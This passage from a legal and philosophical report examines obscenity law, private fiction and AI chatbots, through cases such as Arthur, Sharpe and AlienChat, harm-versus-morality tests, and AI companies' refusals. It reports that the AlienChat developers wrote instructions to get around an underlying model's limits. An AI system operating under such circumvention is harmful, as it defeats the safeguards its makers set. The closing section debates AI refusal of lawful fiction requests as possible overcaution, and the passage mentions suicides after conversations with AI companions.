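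The most important decision on stories concerns Thomas Arthur, who ran a website called Mr. Double from the 1990s until 2019. *United States of America versus Thomas Alan Arthur* (Higginson, 2022) describes a site with more than 25,000 erotic stories by several thousand authors, many of them about rape, murder and child abuse. Full access required a paid subscription. A jury convicted Arthur on nine counts: five over individual stories by other people, one over running the business, and three over drawings that authors used as profile pictures. The judge sentenced him to 40 years.

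The Fifth Circuit read the stories itself, as appeals courts must in obscenity cases, and upheld every conviction based on text. It found that they portrayed violent sexual acts and almost nothing else. Arthur had compared them with *Lolita* and *The Color Purple*, but the judges found only "the most tenuous 'plot'". They reversed the conviction over one drawing, a simple sketch of an adolescent girl alone, because it showed no force and was not patently offensive. Haygood (2023) then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, but the Court declined.

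Arthur's only witness would have been a psychologist, David Ley, who planned to testify about the stories' literary and scientific value. The trial judge excluded him minutes before the trial. The appeals court held that this was a mistake but that his testimony would not have changed the verdict. Judge James Dennis disagreed and would have ordered a new trial. He noted Ley's evidence that such stories may help some people with pedophilic disorder and make them less likely to abuse children. If that is true, a harm-based law would have a good reason to allow some of these stories. Under the *Miller* test, the evidence could help Arthur only by showing that the stories themselves had serious value.

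Arthur's site was large and commercial, which makes it very different from private fiction. But people can still be convicted of obscenity for words meant for one person. In *United States v. Darrin Miller* (2025), the Fourth Circuit upheld Miller's conviction for sending an obscene letter to a child under 16. His victim was a real child who received the letter, so the decision does not support punishing an adult who keeps a story to himself.

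### What is a right to possess worth?

The trial judge dismissed the possession charge against Anderegg, who still faces trial for making the images. The judge refused to extend *Stanley* to production because, as Pfefferkorn (2025) explains in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, *Stanley* was about possession, and in more than half a century the Supreme Court had not recognized a right to produce obscenity. She concludes that prosecutors can still charge someone who generates such images at home, even with a model on their own computer.

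Stanley could own a film without having made it, but someone who uses an AI image generator acquires a picture by making it. A prosecutor who is blocked from charging possession can therefore charge production instead. The charges over the drawings in *Arthur* fell under the same part of the 2003 statute as Anderegg's production charge, and each carried a maximum sentence of 20 years. If courts continue to allow production charges in such cases, the right to possess will protect very few people who generate images for themselves.

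The same part of the statute covers receiving images and keeping them with intent to distribute. Eddie Seaton was convicted under it over anime images on his computer that showed boys with an adult woman. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit rejected his claim that the minor depicted must be real. His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), then asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that a rough cartoon cannot be obscene when no child was involved. Police also found short stories on his desk about the images, but the charge concerned the images themselves.

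Federal law is more lenient toward written stories. The statute used against Anderegg does not apply to them, and the older federal ban on producing obscene matter applies only if the producer intends to transport or distribute it. So someone who writes the invented-child story by hand or with an offline model, and keeps it at home, does not seem to commit a federal obscenity offense.

A hosted service is riskier because the story arrives over the internet. Federal law also prohibits knowingly receiving obscene matter from an "interactive computer service", and Whorley was convicted under that law over his emails. A prosecutor could argue that a user receives the story when the provider's computer sends it to him. The user could reply that he is the story's author and the computer is only his writing tool, but *12 200-Foot Reels* shows that his private purpose would not be enough to protect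 him.

At the hearing in *Arthur*, the government said that everyone who used the website could face a felony charge for possessing obscene material. The judges noted that this could mean "thousands, if not millions, of people". Under *Stanley*, a possession charge should fail against someone who kept a story at home, but a charge of receiving the story would not clearly fail.

States can also try to punish people for writing fiction they keep private. In 2001 Brian Dalton of Columbus, Ohio, was on probation for an offense involving child pornography when a probation officer found his private journal, which contained invented stories about the sexual abuse and torture of children. Ohio's law covered creating obscene material about minors as well as distributing it. Dalton pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison for the journal. In 2003 an appeals court let him withdraw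 the plea because his lawyer had failed to advise him properly. The ruling did not establish a constitutional right to write such a journal.

A court that took the reasoning of *Stanley* seriously would have good grounds to extend it to private writing. Writing for oneself is closer to private thought than buying a film is, and the writer gives no money to anyone who sells obscenity. It would be strange if *Stanley* protected a man who buys an obscene book but not one who writes a story in his own notebook. The court could still treat realistic images differently if someone produced the stronger evidence of harm that *Free Speech Coalition* requires.

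### Stories about real people

The closest American case to the neighbor story is *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997). Abraham Alkhabaz, a University of Michigan student who wrote as Jake Baker, posted a story online in 1995 about the rape and torture of a woman with a classmate's name. Prosecutors eventually based their charges on emails in which he and another man discussed hurting women and girls. The Sixth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the charges. It held that a threat must be communicated to achieve something through intimidation, and said the two men seemed to be sharing fantasies to become friends.

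Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, talked to people online about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew, including his wife. She found the chats and reported him to the authorities. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and in *United States v. Valle* (2015) the Second Circuit agreed. The government accepted that Valle had been fantasizing with 21 of his 24 correspondents, and the court saw no convincing difference between those chats and his chats with the other three, which the government called real. No kidnapping took place, and the planned dates passed without anyone mentioning them.

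Both decisions depend on harm, either a threat or a real agreement to commit a crime. The user with the neighbor story has neither threatened his neighbor nor agreed with anyone to attack him. These courts allowed considerably more than the story involves, since Alkhabaz published a real woman's name and Valle had correspondents who encouraged him. An obscenity charge would still be possible in principle, but it would concern the sexual content, not the use of a real name.

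### Canada's exception for work made alone

Canadian law bans child pornography in writing as well as in pictures. Robin Sharpe, who had photographs of boys and stories he had written, argued that the ban on possession violated his freedom of expression. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law. The Court required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", not scientific proof, and found one partly in the risk that such material encourages offenders or helps them groom children.

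The Court nevertheless added two exceptions. The first covers written or visual material that the accused alone created and keeps, only for personal use. The second covers recordings of lawful sexual activity that the accused made or appears in and keeps private. The Court gave a diary as one example of what the first exception protects. It thought that prosecuting people for such work would intrude deeply on private thought while adding little to the protection of children.

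Unlike the American trial judge in *Anderegg*, the Canadian Court saw that a right to possess material is worth little if making it remains a crime. It therefore applied the exceptions to making the material too. The exceptions do not cover publishing the material or keeping it for publication.

At a new trial in 2002, a judge acquitted Sharpe over the stories and convicted him over photographs. The law then covered only writing that advocated abuse, and the stories described it without advocating it. The judge also found artistic merit in them. In 2005, Parliament extended the law to writing that mainly describes illegal sexual activity with a minor for a sexual purpose, so the exception for private work matters more to story writers now than it did to Sharpe.

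It is unclear whether text written by an AI system counts as the user's own work. The prosecution could say that the user did not create it alone, because the system chose most of the words and he requested the story much as he might order one from a hired writer. The defense could answer that "alone" excludes other people, who might be exploited or corrupted by taking part, but does not exclude machines. The defense's reading fits the Court's reason better, and it is more convincing for a user who plans the plot and rewrites each scene than for one who types a single sentence.

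The Canadian exception also requires that no one but the user keep the material. A story on an offline computer meets that condition, but the provider of a hosted service usually has a copy too. A court could compare this to a diary in a rented storage unit, which still belongs only to its writer. But the exception is narrow, and a user who relied on that comparison would take a serious risk.

### England and the audience of one

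England's Obscene Publications Act 1959 punishes publishing, or keeping for publication for gain, material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. It does not ban simple possession of an obscene story. Separate offenses cover possession of non-photographic sexual images of children and of manuals that give advice on abusing them, but not possession of an ordinary story.

Under the Act, a book can "deprave and corrupt" a reader by affecting his mind, even if he never acts on it. The House of Lords held this in *DPP v Whyte* (1972), where a couple who ran a bookshop argued that their regular customers, mostly middle-aged men, were already depraved. The Lords rejected this defense, holding that a book can corrupt a reader again. In this report's terms, the Act rests largely on moral paternalism, although it allows a defense for work that serves the public good, for example through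 its literary merit.

In *R v Smith* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that sending material to one person is enough for publication under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. Gavin Smith had exchanged fantasies about the sexual abuse of children with one other person in a private internet chat, and the trial judge had ruled that this was not publication. The Act covers giving material or transmitting electronic data to another person, and it does not require more than one recipient.

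*Smith* does not make a user who types a fantasy into a chatbot its publisher, because the user, unlike Smith, has not sent it to another person. The provider is at greater legal risk, because its system transmits a story to a human reader, and on the reasoning in *Smith* one reader is enough for publication. A prosecutor would still have to show that the provider published the story and that it would tend to corrupt that reader, and the provider could dispute both points.

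### Twenty-one readers and a chatbot

Lauren Mastrosa, an Australian novelist who writes as Tori Woods, sent her book *Daddy's Little Toy* to 21 advance readers. Its main character is 18 but acts like a small child in a sexual relationship with an older man. Police arrested Mastrosa in 2025, and a Sydney court convicted her over the book. New South Wales law defines "child abuse material" to include a written description of someone who appears to be, or is implied to be, a child in a sexual situation, if reasonable people would find the description offensive in all the circumstances.

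This definition relies on offense but does not require anyone to have been offended. A court asks how reasonable people would react to the text, and possession is a crime even if nobody else has seen it. Mastrosa's 21 readers made her guilty of more than possession, but she could still have been convicted of possession if she had shown the manuscript to nobody. The law has no equivalent of Canada's exception for work that a person makes and keeps alone. The invented-child story could be criminal under this law even with a single reader.

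AlienChat was a Chinese app on which people talked to AI companions one at a time. Investigators sampled 12,495 of its chats and judged 3,618, about 29%, to be obscene. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two of its developers of producing obscene material for profit. The court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. It found that they had written instructions to get around the limits of the underlying model.

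The users had asked for the conversations, and each chat had only one reader. China's criminal code places this offense among crimes against public order and does not require that anyone be injured or offended, so the developers' convictions rest mainly on legal moralism. The convictions also raise the difficulty Mill saw in punishing the owner of a gambling house but not the gamblers. The court treated the developers as the producers of the chats. A user who closely directed the story could reasonably be called a producer too, but he did not make money from it.

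Both prosecutions led to appeals, so the trial decisions may not be final. The cases differ on who is responsible. Mastrosa wrote her own book and chose its readers, while the AlienChat developers supplied a system whose users directed the scenes. A country could punish authors and leave providers alone, or protect private readers while punishing companies that sell them obscene chats.

### The decisions by ground

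| Decision | What it concerned | Result | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (US, 1969) | Obscene films kept at home | Possession protected | Privacy and freedom of thought; the Court rejected moral paternalism |
| *Paris Adult Theatre* (US, 1973) | Obscene films for willing adults | Ban allowed | Legal moralism, with a possible link to crime |
| *Osborne v. Ohio* (US, 1990) | Photographs of real minors kept at home | Ban on possession upheld | Harm to children |
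| *Free Speech Coalition* (US, 2002) | Images made without real children | Ban struck down | Link to harm too remote |
| *Whorley* (US, 2008) | Obscene cartoons and emails | Convictions upheld | Obscenity: offense and legal moralism |
| *Arthur* (US, 2022) | Stories and drawings on a paid website | All but one conviction upheld | Obscenity: offense and legal moralism |
| *Anderegg* (US, 2026) | AI images kept at home | Possession charge dismissed; other charges remain | Privacy; harm arguments already rejected |
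| *Alkhabaz* (US, 1997) and *Valle* (US, 2015) | Shared fantasies about real women | Threat charges dismissed; conspiracy conviction overturned | No threat or real agreement to cause harm |
| *R v Sharpe* (Canada, 2001) | Private stories and photographs | Ban upheld, with an exception for work made and kept alone | Reasoned fear of harm, limited by private thought |
| *DPP v Whyte* (England, 1972) | Obscene books sold to regular customers | Defense rejected | Moral paternalism |
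| *R v Smith* (England, 2012) | Fantasies sent to one person | One recipient enough for publication | Moral paternalism |
| Mastrosa (Australia) | Novel sent to 21 readers | Convicted at trial | Offense to reasonable people |
| AlienChat (China, 2025) | One-to-one AI chats | Developers jailed at trial | Legal moralism |

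## How can one tell when a harm claim is really a moral objection?

Governments that defend a ban on fiction or images usually argue that the ban prevents harm. In *Anderegg*, for instance, all four of the government's arguments were about danger to real children. Some people who argue this way would drop their objection if the danger turned out not to exist. Others think the material is evil and would want it banned whatever the evidence showed, but they talk about harm because opponents and courts take harm more seriously.

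### How everyone came to argue about harm

In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighborhoods voted to shut down their bars and liquor stores. Earlier temperance campaigners had often called drinking a sin, but Mayor Richard Daley called the closures "a quality of life issue" and talked about home values, children and the elderly. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, gives many examples of the same change. By the 1990s, campaigners against prostitution, pornography, drugs and gay bathhouses had largely switched from moral arguments to arguments about crime, property prices and AIDS.

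Harcourt thinks this made the harm principle almost useless. Mill, Hart and Feinberg had used it as a threshold, arguing that the law should normally leave conduct alone if it harmed nobody else. But a threshold is useful only if some conduct falls below it. Once campaigners could make a serious harm argument against almost every traditional vice, both sides had to argue about which harms were worse, and the harm principle includes no method for comparing them. Feinberg himself admitted that legislators must finally rely on their "own fallible judgment".

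People on the other side also began to argue about harm. Drug reformers, who had once called smoking marijuana a victimless crime, now asked for "harm reduction" and pointed to the damage done by the war on drugs. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography injures the women who appear in it, leads some men to assault other women and supports discrimination against women in general. When Indianapolis adopted a law based on her work, Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that pornography helps to keep women subordinate. He struck the law down anyway, because in his view this harm only "demonstrates the power of pornography as speech".

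Harcourt considers two replies. One is that the harm principle still protects some conduct, such as masturbation and most lying, that many people think immoral but hardly anyone wants to ban as harmful. The other is that many of the new harm claims are false, or ignore the fact that whoever commits the later crime chooses to do so, so the remedy is to check the claims more strictly. Harcourt answers that the idea of harm alone was never enough to decide which harms counted. Mill also relied on the value of human development, Hart on the evil of suffering and Feinberg on equal respect for persons.

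Harcourt's argument is more convincing for bars than for private fiction. A bar has neighbors, noise and drunk customers, so its opponents can always name some local harm. A story with one reader can lead to harm in only a few ways, so the harm threshold can still rule out some objections to it.

Harcourt also says that campaigners' motives don't matter for his purposes. Smith (2004) is more hostile to the harm principle. In *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, he argues that it lets advocates gain "illicit rhetorical advantage" and should be retired. But an advocate keeps that advantage only if nobody examines the harm claim.

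### England's ban on extreme pornography

In 1979 a British government committee under the philosopher Bernard Williams reported on obscenity and film censorship. Cowen, in *Millian Liberalism and Extreme Pornography* (2016), describes its report as a central liberal defense of sexually explicit material. The committee considered the legal idea of obscenity subjective and unworkable, and pointed to the lack of evidence that pornography led to sexual offenses. It wanted to ban only material whose makers had physically injured someone or exploited underage performers. For everything else, it recommended rules on display to protect children and unwilling viewers.

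In 2008 Parliament banned the possession of "extreme" pornographic images, and extended the ban in 2015. The law now covers explicit, obscene images of sexual acts that threaten someone's life, seriously injure certain parts of the body, or involve corpses or animals, as well as images of nonconsensual penetration. It applies even if willing adults staged the scene. None of the four stories would break this law, because it covers only images, but people could use many of the arguments for it against written fiction.

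The government said it wanted to protect women. Three legal scholars, Clare McGlynn, Erika Rackley and Ian Ward, have defended a ban on extreme pornography, and McGlynn and Ward do so partly in Mill's name. They point out that Mill never defined harm precisely, allowed many exceptions and hated the subordination of women. On their view, the law may prevent "cultural harm", which here means helping to create a society that does not take sexual violence seriously. They also see no value in extreme pornography, so they think a ban would lose nothing worthwhile.

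Cowen replies that Mill's exceptions protect identifiable people, such as a drunkard's children, and that nobody can trace cultural harm to a particular person in this way. He adds that a culture "cannot be convicted or incarcerated". Prosecutors have to charge individuals instead, and they may choose badly. In 2012 they charged Simon Walsh, a lawyer and aide to the mayor of London, over photographs from a private sex party he had attended. A jury acquitted him after experts testified that the acts were relatively safe. By then the case had outed him as gay and derailed his career. Supporters of the law also criticized this prosecution but still defended the principle behind the ban.

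Other critics say that the ban is really about disgust. The sociologist Paul Johnson made disgust central to his analysis of the ban in *Law, Morality and Disgust* (2010). The 2008 Act gives this charge some support, because it covers only images that are "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". An image that made men violent would be just as dangerous if nobody found it disgusting. But the requirement also narrows the ban, so a lawmaker worried about violence might have included it to spare images that few people would want to prosecute.

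In a 2010 article subtitled *A Matter of Harm or Morality?*, the legal scholar Suzanne Ost raised the same issue about fabricated sexual images of children, which Parliament had banned people from possessing in 2009. Making a drawing doesn't require abusing a child, so a defender of the ban has to point to some later harm or argue that the drawing is wrong in itself.

### Do people invent the harm or see it?

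A psychology experiment seems to show that people condemn an act first and look for the harm afterward. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. One of the stories they used was about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on vacation. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer to each other. The plot of Julie and Mark's story is very similar to that of the incest story, but the students judged the characters rather than a reader.

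At first, only 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. The interviewer then challenged their reasons, for example by reminding them that nobody had been harmed. By the end, 32% said it was OK. Many of the others could not defend their view but kept it anyway, which Haidt called *moral dumbfounding*. He concluded that people feel a flash of revulsion, immediately judge the act wrong and then search for reasons.

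Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students hadn't believed the story. In their first study, 24 students rated how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. They largely accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (an average of 83), but not that the sex would leave their relationship undamaged (25) or have no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

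In the second study, Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 students. Twenty-one disapproved, and none of the 19 who heard the interviewer's counterarguments changed their minds. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. Yet none of the 21 believed that the sex would be free of bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

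In the third study, researchers looked among 53 students for people who truly had no reasons for their judgment. Only 14 believed both that Julie and Mark had caused no harm and that breaking a moral rule is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these had said that what the siblings did was not OK. After follow-up interviews, only one still held this judgment and could not reconcile it with his other answers. Disgust predicted disapproval on its own, but not after the researchers controlled for whether students believed the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed.

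That result doesn't show that everyone else relied on harm. The researchers counted "incest is inherently wrong" as a reason, and 42% of the students chose the view that breaking an established moral rule for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed. But when those students were asked why, about 71% mentioned bad consequences for people in general. So an objection that sounds purely moral can rest on a belief about harm.

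These samples were all small groups of students, and dumbfounding may not be as rare as Royzman and colleagues suggest. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe a later experiment by Haidt's group in which half the participants had to do a distracting task. These participants were dumbfounded more often, but their moral judgments stayed the same, as we would expect if the judgments did not depend much on reasoning. The notes cite further evidence for this effect from a 2023 study.

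DeScioli, Gilbert and Kurzban (2012) reported in *Indelible Victims and Persistent Punishers in Moral Cognition* that people who condemned acts meant to have no victim tended to name one. In 2014, Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward studied "harmless wrongs", such as having sex with a corpse, and concluded that people infer harm quickly and automatically when they think an act is wrong. If so, people who name a victim are not necessarily making one up to win an argument.

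In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) develop this into a general account in which people understand wrongdoing as one person damaging another who is vulnerable. They use it to explain disagreements over politics and religion. According to *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, a Southern Baptist preacher thanked the researchers for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. Critics replied in *Volkswagen Moral Psychology*, for the same society, that Gray and his colleagues define harm so broadly that it includes damage to groups, institutions and even the spirit. Almost any moral objection would count as a harm claim under that definition.

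People may also be judging the person rather than the act. The psychologists Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants struggled to explain why a harmless but offensive act was wrong, but found it easier to justify a low opinion of the person who did it. Someone who hears about the user with the invented-child story may be thinking, "What kind of man wants to read that?" A babysitting agency could reasonably ask that question, but fearing what the man might do is different from believing that the text will make him do it.

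A critic may invent a harm to defend a judgment already made, or may sincerely see harm because the act seems wrong. We often can't tell which, and the critic may not know either. When deciding on a law, it makes more sense to test the claim than to guess at the motive, because the claim can be true or false whether or not the critic believes it.

### A test in five questions

These questions help to show whether an objection really depends on harm:

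1. *Who is the victim, and how would the story lead to that person's injury?* An invented character doesn't count. "Women" or "society" might, but the critic has to say which people would be worse off and what would happen to them.
2. *What evidence would make the critic withdraw?* It might be a ten-year study in which readers of violent stories committed no more assaults than similar people who didn't read them. If no possible result would be enough, the objection doesn't depend on what the stories do.
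3. *Would the objection persist if the risk disappeared?* The critic should imagine a case in which the harm could not happen and say whether the story would then be acceptable.
4. *Does the critic object equally to published novels and to other things that carry the same risk?* If not, there should be a relevant difference. An AI system can adapt a story to its reader, for example, but then the objection is to the adaptation and not to the subject of the story.
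5. *Does the restriction fit the harm?* It should target the dangerous cases and leave the rest alone as far as possible. A law meant to protect women from violence fits badly if prosecutors use it against a gay man over pictures of consenting adults.

If an objection involves no possible victim, it is not a harm claim. The other answers are less conclusive. A critic who would still object if there were no risk may have two objections, one about harm and one about morality, and the harm objection may be sound. Careless drafters with a real harm in mind may write a restriction that fits it badly.

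The third question is easy to ask badly. The students in Royzman's interviews went on believing that Julie and Mark would suffer even after the interviewer said they would not. A critic who says that a "harmless" story should still be illegal may also not believe it is harmless. The questioner should check this and make clear that moral reasons are allowed, because critics may otherwise feel they have to find a harm or say nothing.

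### Five common justifications

**"It normalizes abuse"** can mean that the invented-child story makes its reader more likely to abuse a real child. That is a harm claim with a possible victim, and long-term studies could provide evidence for or against it. But it can also mean that the story presents abuse as normal, which a story can do without changing what any reader thinks.

One test is whether the critic would still ban the story if its only reader were a dying man who will never leave his hospital room or talk to anyone about it. A critic who would still ban it has a moral objection. A critic concerned about harm should be at least as worried about a published novel that presents abuse in the same way to thousands of readers, unless there is evidence that AI stories affect people more. Evidence of danger might justify restrictions on people with a history of abuse before it justified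 a ban for everyone.

The claim that a story "degrades human dignity" is usually a moral objection. Critics who make it often can't name anyone who would be injured, and may not think they need to. The victim in the murder story doesn't exist, so he has no dignity to lose. If the critic means that the story expresses contempt for human beings, crime surveys would be irrelevant, and the contempt would be the same if the user deleted the text a minute later. The objection also applies to many published novels.

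The objection becomes a harm claim if the critic thinks, as MacKinnon does about pornography, that readers will treat real women worse. The critic then has to show how one man's reading would affect his conduct. The neighbor story is different because it is about a real person, who may feel degraded if he finds the text. But while the text stays private, someone who says it has already degraded him is making a claim about what he is owed, not about an injury researchers could measure.

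One argument for restricting private fiction is that children might find it. A child could open a parent's laptop and read something frightening or sexual, and researchers could find out how often this happens. But there is no such risk if the user lives alone, never has children to visit and deletes the story after reading it. A critic who would still ban the story in that case objects to something other than the risk to children.

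A critic who objects to private fiction because a child might find it probably accepts that adults may keep horror novels, whisky and medicines at home, although a child could find those too. A password, a content filter or a separate account for the child would remove most of the danger. The risk to children is a good reason for these measures, but not for a rule about what an adult may write.

**"It insults survivors."** As a claim about harm, this is incomplete, because an insult need not injure anyone. A survivor could be harmed if she came across the story and it brought back symptoms of trauma. That risk depends on how likely she is to see it, so a published novel would normally pose a greater risk than a private chat.

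A critic might object to a private story about abuse even if no survivor will ever know about it, and even if the user is a survivor writing about his own childhood. That critic probably thinks nobody should treat abuse as entertainment, which is a moral claim. If the critic would drop the objection because the user is a survivor, the objection is to the user's attitude, and banning the text would be a poor way to address it.

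**"It helps offenders groom."** This is the most definite harm of the five. Police files and interviews with victims could show how often abusers use stories this way and whether AI has made it more common. However, a user who shows the story to nobody isn't using it to groom anyone.

Someone who would also ban a story its writer never shares should say whether the same reasoning covers the other things abusers use. Laws already prohibit showing children sexual material, and a more specific rule might also bar AI systems from writing sexual stories addressed to a child or worded for a young reader. That rule would stop an abuser from ordering material for a particular victim but still let a novelist write about abuse for adults.

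### China's rules for AI companions

China's new rules on AI companions combine claims about harm with openly moral aims. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that five government bodies published the rules in April, with effect from July 15. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction. A tool that only wrote the murder story on request would probably fall outside them, although China's general rules on generative AI would still apply.

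Several requirements address specific dangers. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. If a user seems about to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Users who show signs of addiction must get reminders that they are talking to an AI, and a notice every two hours of how long they have been using it. But the same rules also require providers to respect "social morality and ethics", and they forbid obscene content and anything that violates "socialist core values".

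The test therefore gives different results for different parts of the rules. The duty to respond to a suicidal user is meant to protect a clear potential victim, and regulators could check whether it saves lives. For adults, though, it is paternalistic, since the person it protects is the user. The ban on obscenity applies even to healthy adults who are not at all dependent on the service. It rests at least partly on legal moralism, as the rules' open mention of morality shows.

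*'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed AI companion services to comply with regulations. Li Linlin, 24, lost an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. Experts told Fu that suicides in the United States after conversations with AI companions may have worried Chinese regulators. Many Chinese users suspect the government has another motive, to get women to have more children. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, said the authorities ban any app that keeps women "too engaged to give birth in real life".

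The text of the rules gives this suspicion only limited support. The rules protect minors most strongly and add safeguards for the elderly, and a government trying to raise the birth rate soon would not target either group. But they also bar providers from designing services to replace real social relationships, for users of any age. Dependency is an imperfect explanation too. ByteDance directed users of its closed service to another of its apps, where they can build AI characters and stories. If people can become just as dependent on that app, closing the first service may have caused distress without removing much of the danger.

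### The opposite mistake

A moral motive is not enough reason to dismiss a harm claim. A temperance campaigner may believe that drinking is a sin and still be right that closing a bar would prevent fights outside it. Similarly, a critic's disgust at the invented-child story does not refute the critic's evidence about child abuse. Opponents of a ban have motives too. A user may want to keep his stories and a provider may want to keep its customers, but neither motive is evidence about whether the stories are safe.

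Weak evidence of harm also doesn't show that there is no harm. In the invented example of a million readers, stories could lead to dozens of attacks without an ordinary study detecting them. Feinberg faced similar uncertainty about pornography in the 1980s. He recommended "a kind of uneasy skepticism" about its effects on third parties, but wrote that if good evidence of harm appeared, a liberal "should have no hesitation in using the criminal law" to prevent it.

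That is a good liberal answer to the second question. Someone who would reject a ban no matter how many people the stories injured is also defending a moral principle, perhaps an absolute right to private thought. The principle may be a good one, but it needs its own argument, and presenting it as a conclusion from the research would be misleading.

Moralists can also make their moral arguments openly. Devlin and Stephen did, and many of the students in Royzman's third study said that an act could be wrong without harming anyone. If opponents treat every moral argument as illegitimate, moralists have a reason to present theirs as claims about harm, and then to read weak studies generously because they want the result. A legislator who believes that the invented-child story is evil can say so. Opponents can then ask why that justifies involving the police, which another survey would not settle.

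## May an AI company refuse to write what the law may not forbid?

Mill, Feinberg and Devlin asked what could justify forcing someone to stop doing something. Refusing to write a story doesn't seem to force anyone, so an AI company may be free to decline one that no law should ban. But some refusals treat users badly, and if enough companies refuse the same thing, the effect can come close to a ban.

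### Is a refusal coercion?

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by whether they would leave a person worse or better off than in the normal course of events. When a company that has never written explicit stories declines to write one, the user is no worse off than before.

What counts as normal can change, though. Nozick imagined a drug dealer who usually sells to an addict for $20 but one day demands that the addict beat somebody up first. Because the addict had come to expect the usual sale, the demand looks more like a threat than an offer. If a service has written a man's stories for two years and suddenly stops, he has also lost something he had reason to expect. The company should at least warn him and let him download his stories, though it doesn't have to continue the service forever.

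Mill allowed people to act on a low opinion of someone. They may avoid his company and prefer other people when doing "optional good offices", meaning favors they don't owe anyone. But they may not make him suffer "for the sake of punishment" when his faults concern only himself. A company that declines to write a story is withholding a service, but closing the user's account because he asked for the story is much more like a punishment, especially if he also uses the account for his job.

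The largest companies reserve the right both to refuse requests and to penalize the users who make them. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or end it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also warn that people who break the rules may lose access, but allow them to appeal. These penalties make sense for someone who keeps trying to get a poison recipe, but they are hard to justify for someone who asked once for a story and accepted the refusal.

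### Can a company refuse as a writer would?

A novelist who writes on commission can turn down the incest story without explaining herself. She might find it dull or unpleasant, or she might not want her name on it. American law protects some refusals of this kind. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding websites that expressed a message she rejected.

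An AI company resembles a novelist in that its system composes the text. A typewriter manufacturer adds nothing to what a customer types, so it would be outrageous for a typewriter to jam at certain words. An AI system that turns one sentence from the user into ten pages contributes much more. If the user writes the scene himself and asks only for spelling corrections, the company has a far weaker claim to refuse as an author.

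The company could give several reasons for refusing, and they imply different things about the user. Someone can be *complicit* only in a wrong, so a company that refuses in order to avoid complicity implies that the user, or somebody he may later influence, does wrong. This reason fits the neighbor story better than the murder story. Reasons of *conscience* can be more personal. A writer who was abused as a child might be unable to write about abuse and still think her client innocent. Concern about *association* requires even less moral judgment, since a company may want to be known for its tutoring software rather than for sexual fiction.

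The argument from conscience is weaker for a company than for the novelist, who would have to spend weeks imagining the scene. When a model writes it, no employee has to think about it unless software flags the chat for review. Employees may still object to building a product that writes such scenes, and their objection deserves some weight. But a company with thousands of employees doesn't have one conscience, and its managers may describe a commercial decision as a matter of principle.

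Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is the company's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech at all. A company that claims the freedom to refuse as an author may also find it harder to deny that it is responsible for what its system writes.

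None of these reasons justifies a company in refusing whatever it likes. A company that wrote love scenes between a man and a woman but refused otherwise identical scenes between two men would treat some customers as less acceptable than others. A general rule against explicit scenes doesn't have that fault.

### What if everyone refuses?

Mill thought tyranny by public opinion could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it "leaves fewer means of escape". He also wrote that people "might as well be imprisoned" as shut out of the means of earning a living. This can happen without any official being involved or any single employer intending it, for example if each employer prefers not to hire an atheist.

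AI companies could restrict fiction in a similar way. If one of ten equally good services refuses to write the incest story, the user loses a few minutes opening an account elsewhere. If all ten refuse, he loses much more, even though each company has only done what it was free to do. This could happen without a conspiracy, since the companies may share investors or fear the same bad publicity, and many smaller services depend on a large company's model and must follow its rules.

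How much a user loses when an AI tool refuses him depends on how much worse his next best option is. A fluent writer with a notebook may lose only a convenience. A man whose disability makes writing exhausting loses more, as does someone who writes in a language that only the largest models handle well. If every AI company refuses, most people can still write a story by hand, but they can't provide their own legal advice or medical help, so uniform refusal matters less for fiction than it would for many other uses of AI.

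If the large AI companies all refuse to write the same fiction, the best protection for users is a model they can run on a home computer. But this requires suitable hardware and some technical skill, and the model may write less well than the best hosted ones. Home models therefore weaken the complaint against the large companies but do not remove it. If the state banned people from downloading these models, a company's refusal would become more serious, even if its policy stayed the same.

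One remedy would be a law requiring dominant providers to write any lawful story, but that law would itself coerce the companies. The harm principle protects a company's owners and staff as well as its users, and the loss of one kind of story is probably too small a harm to justify forcing the company to supply it. A less drastic response is to expect more of a company as its market share grows. A small publisher can reject manuscripts on a whim, but a company whose model most people use for most of their writing should have reasons for its refusals that it can defend to those people.

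### What the published rules permit

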